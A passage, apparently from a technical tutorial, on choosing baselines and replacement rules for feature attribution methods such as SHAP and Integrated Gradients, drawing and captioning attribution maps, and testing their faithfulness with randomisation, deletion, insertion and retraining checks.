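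Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited two sets of 100 sentences, so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to neutral sentences, SHAP distinguished the units whose activity had changed from other units fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only emotional word from each sentence, it scored 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many units, each too slight to detect. People who use these scores to look for the effect of something missing will therefore probably overlook it.

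### Compared with what?

The baseline determines both the total that a complete method divides among the features and each feature's share. For the toy X-ray, three baselines give three different sets of Shapley values.

| Baseline (a, b) | Score at baseline | Region A | Region B | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Why is the score higher than for a clear X-ray? |
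| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Why has the score risen since last month, when region A had a faint shadow? |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Why is the score higher than for a patient with the same region A and a clear region B? |

In the middle row, the score rises by 0.5 from last month to now. Restoring region A's present evidence raises the score from 0.5 to 1, and so does restoring region B's, because 0.5 + 0.6 is above the cap. Whichever region is restored first gets the whole 0.5, so each averages 0.25 over the two orders. In the last row the score hasn't risen, so there is nothing to divide. A radiologist comparing this patient with a healthy one would want the first row, while one following the illness from month to month would want the middle row.

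SHAP software usually compares the input with a set of records and averages the results. Averaging over the three baselines in the table would give about 0.32 and 0.18. The average is a sensible summary if the set represents the people the reader has in mind, but it is not the answer to any of the three questions.

For photographs, many people use a black image as the baseline. Integrated Gradients then gives black pixels a score of zero, as gradient times input does, because they don't differ from the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows a photograph of a killer whale whose map leaves out the black parts of the whale. The same problem can occur with data in a table. If the baseline for blood sugar is zero, a patient's reading of zero gets a score of zero, even though it would mean death.

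Every alternative has a fault of its own:

- An average-colour image is blind to that colour instead of to black.
- A blurred copy of the photograph has no single blind colour, but it favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when one blurs it.
- Random noise matches some pixels by chance, so one has to average over many noisy images.
- The image with every pixel as far as possible from the original has no blind spots, but it still contains a lot of information about the original, so it is a poor stand-in for missing information.
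- A set of training photographs gives a realistic range of values for each pixel, but needs more computation before the average settles down.

Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. In an experiment on 500 photographs in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), Integrated Gradients also did better with those baselines. It scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred one. A map scores well on this measure if inserting its highest-scoring pixels raises the class score and deleting them lowers it.

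But such a test also has to replace the deleted pixels with something. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the blurred baseline did especially well when the test deleted pixels by blurring them, so which baseline scores best may depend partly on the choice of test. The article doesn't name a best baseline.

*FRInGe* (2026) describes averaging over several baselines as a common remedy. It cites work in particle physics where averaging over ordinary background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros. Using background events as the baseline suits a physicist who wants to know what distinguishes an unusual event from the background.

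*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies the same idea to microscope slides of tissue, which the software cuts into patches and encodes as lists of numbers. A list of zeros may have an unintended meaning to the classifier, and an average over the dataset leans towards the more common class. For a slide with a tumour, the method therefore uses patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline. The resulting map helps explain why the classifier chose tumour over healthy tissue, which is probably the pathologist's question. This baseline wouldn't explain why the classifier chose one type of tumour over another.

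### Replacing features that go together

When a method compares the input with a set of records, it also needs a rule for combining the features it keeps with values for the features it removes. Suppose it keeps a set S of features with values x_S. The marginal rule takes the values of the other features from randomly chosen records, ignoring what the method has kept:

v(S) = E[F(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional rule averages the class score only over records consistent with the kept values:

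v(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here E means the average, and X is a random record. If a method keeps "pregnant" and removes "sex", the marginal rule will create some records of pregnant men, while the conditional rule won't. The two rules agree when all the features are independent.

An extreme example shows how far they can differ. A table has two columns, and column 2 is an exact copy of column 1. The model outputs the value in column 1 and ignores column 2. Both values are 1 in the row being explained, and each column has a mean of 0.

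Under the marginal rule, keeping column 1 gives a score of 1, and keeping only column 2 gives 0, because the model then gets a random value for column 1. Column 2 never adds anything, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). Under the conditional rule, keeping only column 2 also gives 1, since any record with a 1 in column 2 has a 1 in column 1. Whichever column is added first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

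The answer (1, 0) suits a developer checking which column the model reads, and (0.5, 0.5) suits an auditor looking for proxies. Patel cites a paper in which Chen and colleagues describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", with neither correct for every purpose.

The effect is smaller when the correlation is weaker. If the two columns followed a joint normal distribution with standard deviations of 1, the conditional rule would give (0.6, 0.4) at a correlation of 0.8 and (0.9, 0.1) at a correlation of 0.2.

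The objection to the marginal rule is that it tests the model on records that can't exist. Suppose a second model outputs six times column 1 minus five times column 2. Since the columns are always equal, this model gives the same output as the first one for every real record. But the marginal rule mixes a 1 in one column with other values in the other column, and its Shapley values for the second model are (6, −5). Training doesn't favour either model over the other, so the large scores reflect behaviour that never occurs on real records. The conditional rule gives (0.5, 0.5) for both models.

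The 6 and the −5 would only confuse an applicant, but a developer might still want to see them, because they show that the output will go badly wrong if a clerk mistypes one column.

Impossible records occur easily in practice. Patel notes that if LIME varies one-hot columns separately, it creates people with two occupations or none. Patel also cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that someone can exploit such records to hide a model's bias. The model discriminates on real records but not on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP use, so the explanations don't reveal the bias.

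The conditional rule avoids impossible records but is hard to compute. Twenty yes/no features allow about a million combinations, so a hospital with 10,000 patients has no patients for most of them. Another statistical model has to estimate the missing averages, and any errors it makes end up in the attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey recommend using the marginal rule by default for tree models and adding the conditional rule when features are closely related for a structural reason, such as one column being calculated from another. That seems reasonable for developers, but an auditor looking for proxies needs the conditional scores from the start.

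### How much does ordinary correlation matter?

Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, investigated this with simulated data in *Explainability in machine learning*, published in June 2026 on the staff blog, Bank Underground. They generated tables with 50,000 rows, 50 features and an outcome equal to a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated about as much as in typical economic data in the other, with a median absolute correlation of 0.20. They trained four kinds of model, ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two global methods, and compared these rankings with the weights used to generate the data.

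Over 500 runs, the rankings matched the true weights almost perfectly when the features were independent. With correlated features, the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and the agreement in some runs was negative. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten, and features with little or no weight took their place.

Cickovic and Serafino's comparison can't establish their conclusion that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour, because the true weights describe how they made the data, not what the trained models learned. When features overlap, a model can rely on the wrong one of two similar features and still predict well, and a faithful map of that model would score badly in this test. The simulation works better as a warning to people who use attribution scores to learn about the world, one of the most common goals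 in the survey by Moshkovitz's group.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest putting correlated features into groups and reporting one score per group. This works for the duplicated column. Treated as a single feature, the two columns get a score of 1 under either replacement rule and for either model. The reader no longer learns which column the model uses, which was the only thing in dispute in this example. In real data, the groups will often be correlated with each other, and Cickovic and Serafino admit that defining sensible groups can become a research task of its own.

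### How often methods disagree, and what people do about it

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found the explanations disagreed. They cared most about whether the methods chose the same top features, but also about the order of the features and the signs of their scores. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all thought the sizes of scores from different methods weren't comparable, which is correct, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things.

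The group then compared six methods on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which has seven features and a risk score for reoffending for each of 4,937 criminal defendants in the United States. For a neural network trained to predict whether that score was high or low, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Sampling error isn't the main explanation for these disagreements, because the group increased the number of samples until the results settled, and KernelSHAP used all 128 subsets of the seven features.

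The pattern of agreement suggests a better explanation, which is that the methods measure different things. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently agreed less. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two measure contributions relative to a baseline, so the pairs would differ even if every calculation were perfect.

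Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, the correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored superpixels, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the unit being scored may matter a great deal. This is plausible, but the two pairs differ in method as well as unit size, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to either.

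In a second study, 25 people, about half of whom had also been interviewed, saw pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which one they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned plausibility, meaning which explanation matched the person's intuition.

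Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half of them resolved the disagreements with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and 36% had no clear way to resolve them. Only two people proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods agree about it. This could help people who have to present explanations, but the test on GPT-2 showed that agreement is the wrong target if the aim is faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output in the same units, then comparing their baselines and replacement rules, and then measuring the approximation error of each. A disagreement needs a deeper explanation only if it remains after these checks. The checks would probably show that many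 of the conflicts the data scientists described arose because the methods were measuring different things.

### Settings to report

Sarpong and Commey have turned these choices into a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attribution scores. They illustrate it with a made-up report on a credit model.

| What to state | Example for a credit model |
|---|---|
| The model and the output it explains | Boosted decision trees; one applicant's probability of default |
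| The unit, any grouping, and changes made for display | The 14 columns of the table |
| The baseline | 1,000 records from the training data |
| The replacement rule | Marginal |
| The path, or how the method samples subsets | TreeSHAP, which needs no sampling of subsets |
| Which axioms hold | The four Shapley axioms, and consistency |
| Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | None from sampling, since the calculation is exact |
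| A check that the scores depend on what the model learned | Scores barely resemble those of a randomised model |
| A measure of faithfulness or stability | Squared error of 0.012 in predicting the effect of random noise |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The baseline and the replacement rule are the most important lines to include, because a study that omits either one hasn't fully specified what its Shapley values mean. The checklist is a proposal, not an established standard, and one gap in the example is that "the 14 columns of the table" doesn't show whether someone first grouped ages or incomes into ranges. Hwang's group and Patel found in their experiments that such grouping can change the scores.

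The checklist also has no item on when the researchers chose their settings. A team that tries four baselines and publishes the map that looks best has selected that map for plausibility, even if the team reports the baseline accurately. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the baseline based on the reader's question before anyone sees a map.

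## Drawing the scores and reading the picture

After someone has chosen the baseline and every other setting, software still has to turn each attribution score into a colour or a bar length. Two people can draw the same scores in ways that lead readers to opposite conclusions.

### Keeping or dropping the sign

Suppose a pneumonia classifier's attribution scores for four regions of an X-ray are 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.6. Regions 1 and 2 count towards pneumonia and region 4 counts against it. Software normally rescales the scores before colouring the map, and four ways of doing so give these values:

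| Rescaling | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the largest size | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Drop the signs, then stretch to fill 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Set negative scores to 0, then make the rest add up to 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the signs, then stretch to fill 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0 |

The first row suits a scale with one colour for positive scores, another for negative scores and a neutral shade at zero, so the reader can see that region 4 counts against pneumonia. In the second row, region 4 is the second-brightest spot, and a radiologist would probably take it for a sign of the disease. In the third row, region 4 disappears. The last row is the most confusing, because region 3 gets a medium colour despite its score of zero, and the evidence against pneumonia gets the colour that usually means no evidence.

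*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses the first method, which leaves scores of zero unchanged. *GeoXplain* (2026) describes a tool for explaining weather models. The tool uses a two-colour scale by default when the scores are signed.

There can be good reasons to drop the sign. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) uses the second method to compare attribution methods, because only some of them produce negative scores. This puts all the scores on one scale, but the comparison can no longer show whether a method gets the direction of the evidence wrong. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the third method to predict which objects people look at, and finds that discarding negative scores works best. That is a good reason to discard them when predicting gaze, but a doctor may need to know which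 inputs counted against a diagnosis.

The sign of a plain gradient may carry little information about the object in a photograph. As Smilkov and colleagues explain, a dark ball on a bright background can have negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background can have positive ones. They got clearer maps for photographs by ignoring the signs. The signs were informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their data.

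Each pixel in a colour photograph usually has three scores, one each for red, green and blue, which the software has to combine. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, warn that this step can also change the meaning of a map. If the three scores are 3, −3 and 0, their average is 0 but their largest absolute value is 3, so the pixel could be blank or among the brightest, depending on which the software uses.

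The colours have no fixed meaning. SHAP's charts of single predictions use red for features that raise the class score, while the maps by Tětková and colleagues use red for pixels that lower it.

### Scaling each map to its own maximum

If all four X-ray scores were a hundred times smaller, the numbers in the table and the picture would stay the same. A radiologist comparing two patients could therefore see equally vivid maps even if the regions of one patient's X-ray barely affected the classifier's output.

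Tětková's group ran into this problem with a network that detects fungal infection and missing skin in photographs of barley grains. To fix it, they use one colour scale for the whole set of images, with the strongest colour at the 99th percentile of all scores, so that a few extreme pixels don't determine the scale. A shared scale works only for maps made with the same attribution method.

A shared scale also allows a map to be blank, which is sometimes correct. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) used a shared scale to study a curve-detecting unit in an image network. Patches of plain colour neither raised nor lowered the unit's activity, and their maps highlighted nothing. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), whose maps show where a chosen concept appears in an image, found that scaling each map separately substantially increased the highlighting in images that didn't contain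 the concept.

### Clipping extreme scores

Drawing every score in strict proportion can also hide most of the attribution. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used Integrated Gradients to explain why a network recognised a fireboat in a photograph. The unclipped map showed some of the boat's water jets but not the boat. It looked much like a map of the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held only 7.7% of the total attribution. Across 63 images of about a million pixels each, it took around 150,000 pixels per image to cover 80% of the total.

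The rest was invisible because a few pixels had far larger scores than the others. To see 75% of the fireboat's positive attribution, a reader would have to make out pixels with scores 1/25 of the largest. If the largest score is drawn at a brightness of 255, these pixels are drawn at about 10, which looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile gives every score above that level the same maximum colour. This raises the faint pixels to about 50, which is visible, but makes the top 1% of pixels look equally important.

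Clipping the low end of the range hides evidence. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) gives every pixel below the 80th percentile the same lowest value, so the evidence looks concentrated in a few places even if it is spread out.

Sundararajan and colleagues also asked five ophthalmologists to compare clipped and unclipped maps of the same scores for 87 retinal photographs. The doctors preferred the unclipped maps about two to one. They found that the unclipped maps more often missed important features but less often highlighted irrelevant ones. The clipping was fairly aggressive, from the 30th to the 95th percentile, so gentler clipping might have done better.

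But the network may still use a feature that is irrelevant to the disease. One clipped map highlighted a notch in the photograph, and the group suspected that the network had learned to associate the notch with certain cameras and therefore with certain patients. A doctor might find this highlight distracting, but a developer would want to see it. The group suggests giving readers a slider to adjust the clipping.

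### Smoothing, overlays and enlarged grids

Image software can tidy a map by filling small holes and removing isolated specks. This makes the map easier to read, but it can also remove signs of disease, because some of them appear as tiny spots in a retinal photograph. In a second comparison, on 51 photographs, the ophthalmologists preferred outlines around the highlighted regions to clipped colours, again by about two to one. However, the outlines left out important features more often, probably because the smoothing had removed small ones before the software drew the outlines.

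Colour laid over an image hides what is underneath. A semi-transparent overlay also mixes the brightness of the map with that of the image, so the same score can look stronger over white bone than over a dark lung. Contour lines or a button that turns the map off avoid these problems.

Enlarging a coarse map makes it look more precise than it is. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a network to recognise 38 hand signs and checked it with Grad-CAM maps of 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. When the software blends a cell with a value of 0.2 into a neighbour with 0.8, the picture shows values in between, such as 0.5, that Grad-CAM did not calculate. This blending produces the edge of the highlighted area, which a reader can mistake for the edge of a finger.

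This matters because some of the signs differ only in how far one finger bends. The network's most common mistake was to take sign 12 for sign 36, which it did on three of 1,103 test images. Ahmed and Syfullah show an example in which the maps for both signs cover the same fist and thumb, and they say the difference between the signs is too fine for the grid to resolve. The map can therefore help show that the network used the hand rather than the brightly coloured lockers behind it, but it can't show which detail of the hand led to the mistake.

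### Reading a SHAP waterfall chart

A waterfall chart explains a single prediction made from tabular data. According to SHAP's *waterfall plot* guide, the chart starts at the bottom with the expected value of the model's output (its average over the comparison records). Each row then moves this total up (red) or down (blue) until the total reaches the model's output for this case.

Suppose a loan model has 13 features and its average predicted probability of default is 0.30. For one applicant, missed payments add 0.20, income adds 0.12, length of employment subtracts 0.08, and a row for "10 other features" adds 0.02. The total is 0.56, the applicant's predicted probability of default.

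The row for the other features may hide large effects that nearly cancel out. SHAP lists features from the largest score to the smallest and merges the smallest into one row when the plot would exceed its limit, which is ten rows by default. Here the merged row could contain five features that add 0.06 each, four that subtract 0.07 each and one with no effect. Together, the five would raise the score by more than missed payments do.

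The totals partway up the chart are not predictions either. The total just before the row for missed payments is 0.36, but the model wouldn't necessarily output 0.36 for the same applicant with a clean payment record, because each bar is a Shapley average.

The starting value is also easy to misread. *Leveraging explainable AI for gut microbiome-based colorectal cancer classification* shows charts for four cancer patients that all start at 0.53, the model's average output over its training data. That average is far higher than the share of the general population with the disease.

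Readers also need to check the units. SHAP charts often show log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, so bars of the same length can represent very different changes in probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98.

### Reading a SHAP summary plot

A summary plot, or beeswarm plot, shows many predictions at once. In SHAP's *beeswarm plot* guide, each row is a feature and each dot is one case, such as one loan applicant. The dot's horizontal position shows the feature's attribution score for that case, and its colour shows the feature's value, normally from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up where many cases have similar scores. If the row for missed payments has red dots on the right and blue dots on the left, more missed payments generally go with a higher predicted risk of default.

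Red therefore means "raises the score" in a waterfall chart and "has a high value" in a summary plot. Colour is especially confusing for categories coded as numbers. SHAP's own *Scatter Density vs. Violin Plot* guide expresses uncertainty about whether blue means male or female in one of its examples.

By default, the plot shows the ten features whose scores have the largest average size. This can hide a feature that matters a lot for a few people. If a feature has a score of 0.9 for 20 of 1,000 applicants and zero for everyone else, its average is only 0.018. It would rank below a feature with a score of 0.05 for everyone and might not appear at all, so an auditor looking for unfair treatment of a small group could miss it. The plot also doesn't show which dots belong to the same person, so readers can't tell which features acted together.

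### How data scientists read these charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, and others used an additive model, which adds up one curve per feature so that people can inspect each curve directly. The researchers had planted six common problems for them to find. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a suspicious spike at that age in the charts.

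On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, and only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38, couldn't explain it, and decided it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly.

The group then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Only 5.6% accurately described what the score axis meant on a chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half didn't understand the axis at all, and often thought it showed the model's predictions or the true classes. These figures may understate what people knew, because respondents had to explain the axis in their own words, and the group counted answers that just repeated the axis title as only superficially accurate.

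Some respondents saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents were less confident in the model than those who saw the real charts. But both sets of respondents rated the explanations about equally reasonable and were about equally willing to deploy the model. People who saw the additive model's charts read them more accurately than people who saw SHAP's, although the two tools explained different models.

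In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, including Kaur, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on a model that predicted who survived the Titanic sinking. On ten multiple-choice questions, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. Their confidence was similar, at 5.95 and 6.1 out of 7.

Novices let the charts guide them, studied each one closely and went back to check before answering. Experts started with their own ideas about the data, looked at one typical chart and skimmed the rest. They often preferred to write their own code, and several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model. Naqvi and colleagues think these habits explain the scores better than ability does. That is plausible because many of the questions were about the charts.

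Novices sometimes misread the charts even when they studied them closely. One concluded from a chart that men were more likely than women to survive the Titanic, when the reverse was true, and then treated a single prediction as confirmation.

The study is too small to show that novices read SHAP charts better than experts. The gap is less than one question out of ten, and scores varied so much within each group that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 in the novices' favour. The expert and novice labels are also doubtful. The cutoff for experts was 67% on a test of AI knowledge, but the researchers adjusted some labels after interviews, leaving seven of the 11 novices above the cutoff and one expert at 45%. All the participants were between 21 and 30, and they used one familiar dataset for about an hour. In Kaur's much larger survey, people with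 more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately. The study's observations of how people worked are probably more useful than its scores.

### Rules for drawing and captioning a map

- Name the class, its score, the attribution method and the baseline, if the method uses one.
- If the scores have signs, keep zero neutral and say what each colour means. Orange and blue are safer than red and green, which many colour-blind readers can't tell apart.
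- Use the same scale for all the maps that readers will compare, and print its numbers beside them.
- Report any clipping or smoothing, and the share of the total attribution that remains visible.
- Put the untouched image next to the map.
- Draw the cells of a coarse grid as squares, or state their size.
- On a SHAP chart, give the units and describe the comparison records.
- Before using the map, ask a few of its intended readers to explain it in their own words. Confidence ratings aren't a substitute, since Kaur's participants were confident about charts they had misread.

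A caption for an X-ray might read: "SHAP scores for 'pneumonia' (predicted probability 0.91), compared with 200 X-rays of healthy lungs. Orange squares raised the probability and blue squares lowered it. Colours reach full strength at +0.05 and −0.05 on every map in this set. Each square covers 16 by 16 pixels."

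## Testing whether a map reflects the model

A map can have a well-chosen baseline, a sensible colour scale and a full caption and still be wrong about the classifier. Suppose a pneumonia map highlights a shadow in the left lung, where a radiologist would also look. The classifier may have used the shadow, but some methods would highlight it whatever the classifier did, and the picture alone can't show which is the case. The map's plausibility is therefore only weak evidence that it is faithful to the classifier.

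A map's plausible appearance is weak evidence that it reflects the model. An edge detector marks the places in a photograph where the brightness changes sharply, without using a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared edge detector output with attribution maps of the same photographs and found some strikingly similar. Someone who sees a bird's outline beside the label "bird" can easily conclude that the classifier recognised the outline, which the researchers warn is confirmation bias.

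Scoring maps against people's markings has the same problem. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used the pointing game, which counts a hit when a map's highest point falls inside a box that people drew around the object. The pointing game measures plausibility, as do the boxes in the Grad-CAM experiment and overlap with radiologists' markings. Tests of faithfulness change the model or its input and check whether the map fits the result.

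### Scrambling what the model learned

If a map explains what a network learned, it should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo's group tested this by replacing the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back through the whole network, and recomputing the maps after each step. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. Such a network can memorise the labels of over 95% of its training images, but it can only guess the labels of new ones. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses gives the same map as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

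Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed a lot when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, so a developer couldn't use them to tell a trained network from an untrained one.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. After the group had randomised several blocks of layers, the maps still showed the shape of a bird, and the pixels still ranked in a similar order by the size of their scores, ignoring sign. When signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so a bird in the image remains visible in the map even when the numbers multiplying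 it are random. Drawing these maps without signs therefore discards the information that depends most on the model.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test's result depends on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even an untrained network's map may highlight it, and for the trained network that is the correct map. Similar maps from the two networks therefore don't show that the method fails. Yona and Greenfeld trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, a task for which the correct map should look different. On this task, Guided Backpropagation's map for the trained network clearly differed from its map for an untrained one.

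This shows that Guided Backpropagation depends on the model to some extent. It doesn't make the method safe for ordinary photographs, where the two maps were almost the same. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation has to depend on the model, but conclude that the check is too weak to choose between methods.

The measure of similarity can also distort the result, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One common measure, the structural similarity index, compares two images patch by patch and depends on how far their pixel values vary together. Two patches of unrelated noise don't vary together, so their similarity is close to zero. Because the test rewards low similarity, a program that ignored the model and drew fresh noise every time would score very well. Plain gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why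 they do well on the test.

Binder's group also argues that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the later layers are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to a stretch of plain grass, no later layer can, so the grass should be blank in the maps from before and after randomisation. Strongly active neurons also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two equally large sets of neurons feed into a neuron with random weights, and the neurons in one set are five times as active. When the active set's total contribution is positive, the quiet set matches it only about 6% of the time. Binder's group also randomised one layer of a network with connections that skip layers. The network's scores for 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

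This defence works while the early layers keep their learned weights, but it doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps survive when all the layers are random. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes/no check of whether a map depends on the model, not to rank methods by how much their maps change. Ahmed and Syfullah used it this way on their sign-language network. They randomised the last stage and the final classification layers, and the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform. They judged this by eye, which is good enough for such a large change.

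### Removing and restoring pixels in order

A map also makes a prediction about the input, namely that removing its highest-scoring pixels should lower the class score quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues turned this into two tests:

- Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the predicted probability of the class after each step. A small area under the resulting curve is good.
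- Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. A large area is good.

Deletion and insertion test only the order of the features, so they can't support a statement such as "this region supplied 70% of the evidence". Take the toy X-ray classifier, with score min(1, a + b), a = 1 and b = 0.6. Removing region A first takes the score from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0, and the area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.55. Removing region B first takes the score from 1 to 1 and then to 0, which gives an area of 0.75. A lower area is better in the deletion test, so maps that rank region A above region B do better. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all rank A first and get 0.55, although they give region A scores of 0.4, 0.625 and 0.7 respectively.

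Ahmed and Syfullah ran both tests on 200 photographs of hand signs.

| Order of the pixels | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

Each area is an average probability. As the pixels disappeared in Grad-CAM's order, the network gave the predicted sign an average probability of 8.1%, compared with 21.1% when they disappeared in random order. As the pixels returned, the average was 88.8% in Grad-CAM's order and 60.5% in random order. The highlighted pixels mattered more to the network than pixels chosen at random.

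Random order is a weak baseline, though. The hand is the main object in these photographs, so a program that found hands without using the classifier would probably beat random order too. An edge detector would have been a stronger baseline.

The areas for random deletion and random insertion, 0.211 and 0.605, are also oddly far apart. If both tests used the same replacement, the areas should be about equal, because removing pixels at random produces the same kinds of partly replaced image as restoring them at random, in the opposite order. Ahmed and Syfullah mention only a blurred replacement, but the gap suggests that deletion used a harsher one. Petsiuk's group deliberately used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred image for insertion.

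Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, produced compact maps around the fingers, while Grad-CAM's maps covered the whole hand. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the broader maps are more faithful because the network gathers evidence from the whole hand. Their insertion result alone would be weak support for this, because insertion favours spread-out maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains this bias and notes that deletion favours sharp maps. When its own method used a finer grid, the deletion area improved from 0.097 to 0.090 while the insertion area worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. Ahmed and Syfullah's conclusion is more convincing because Grad-CAM also scored better on deletion, where its broader maps should have been a disadvantage.

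A more basic problem is that both tests show the classifier images unlike any it was trained on. Petsiuk and colleagues note, for example, that a classifier may mistake an oval patch restored to a plain background for a balloon. If the class score falls after deletion, the missing pixels may have been important, or the network may just be responding to the grey holes left in the photograph.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information about the class, and the original network failed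 mainly because it had not been trained on images like them.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker's group used this finding to build a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The test replaces the pixels that a method scores highest in every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered images. A larger drop in the new network's accuracy means the method was better at finding the informative pixels. The group ran the test on three large collections of photographs, removing 10% to 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting.

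The best-known methods did badly. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random order at every level of removal, and SmoothGrad didn't beat random order either. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the scores from the noisy copies before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance. Hooker and colleagues couldn't fully explain why these two did better.

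One objection to ROAR is that it tests new networks rather than the one the maps explain. As with the duplicated blood test, a new network may do well without a feature the original relied on. The group replies that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the remaining pixels may contain the same information, in which case accuracy should fall suddenly when more pixels are removed.

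The reply assumes that removing pixels only takes information away. Rong, Leemann and colleagues found that it can also add information (*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, 2022). Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. With a good map, ROAR blanks out the object, and the new network can get the answer from the position of the blank area. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad result.

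In an experiment with small photographs of ten classes, a network saw only the shapes of the removed areas, without any pixel values. For one attribution method, it named the right class almost 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the whole photographs. When the shapes reveal this much about the class, we can learn little from ROAR about the pixels that were removed.
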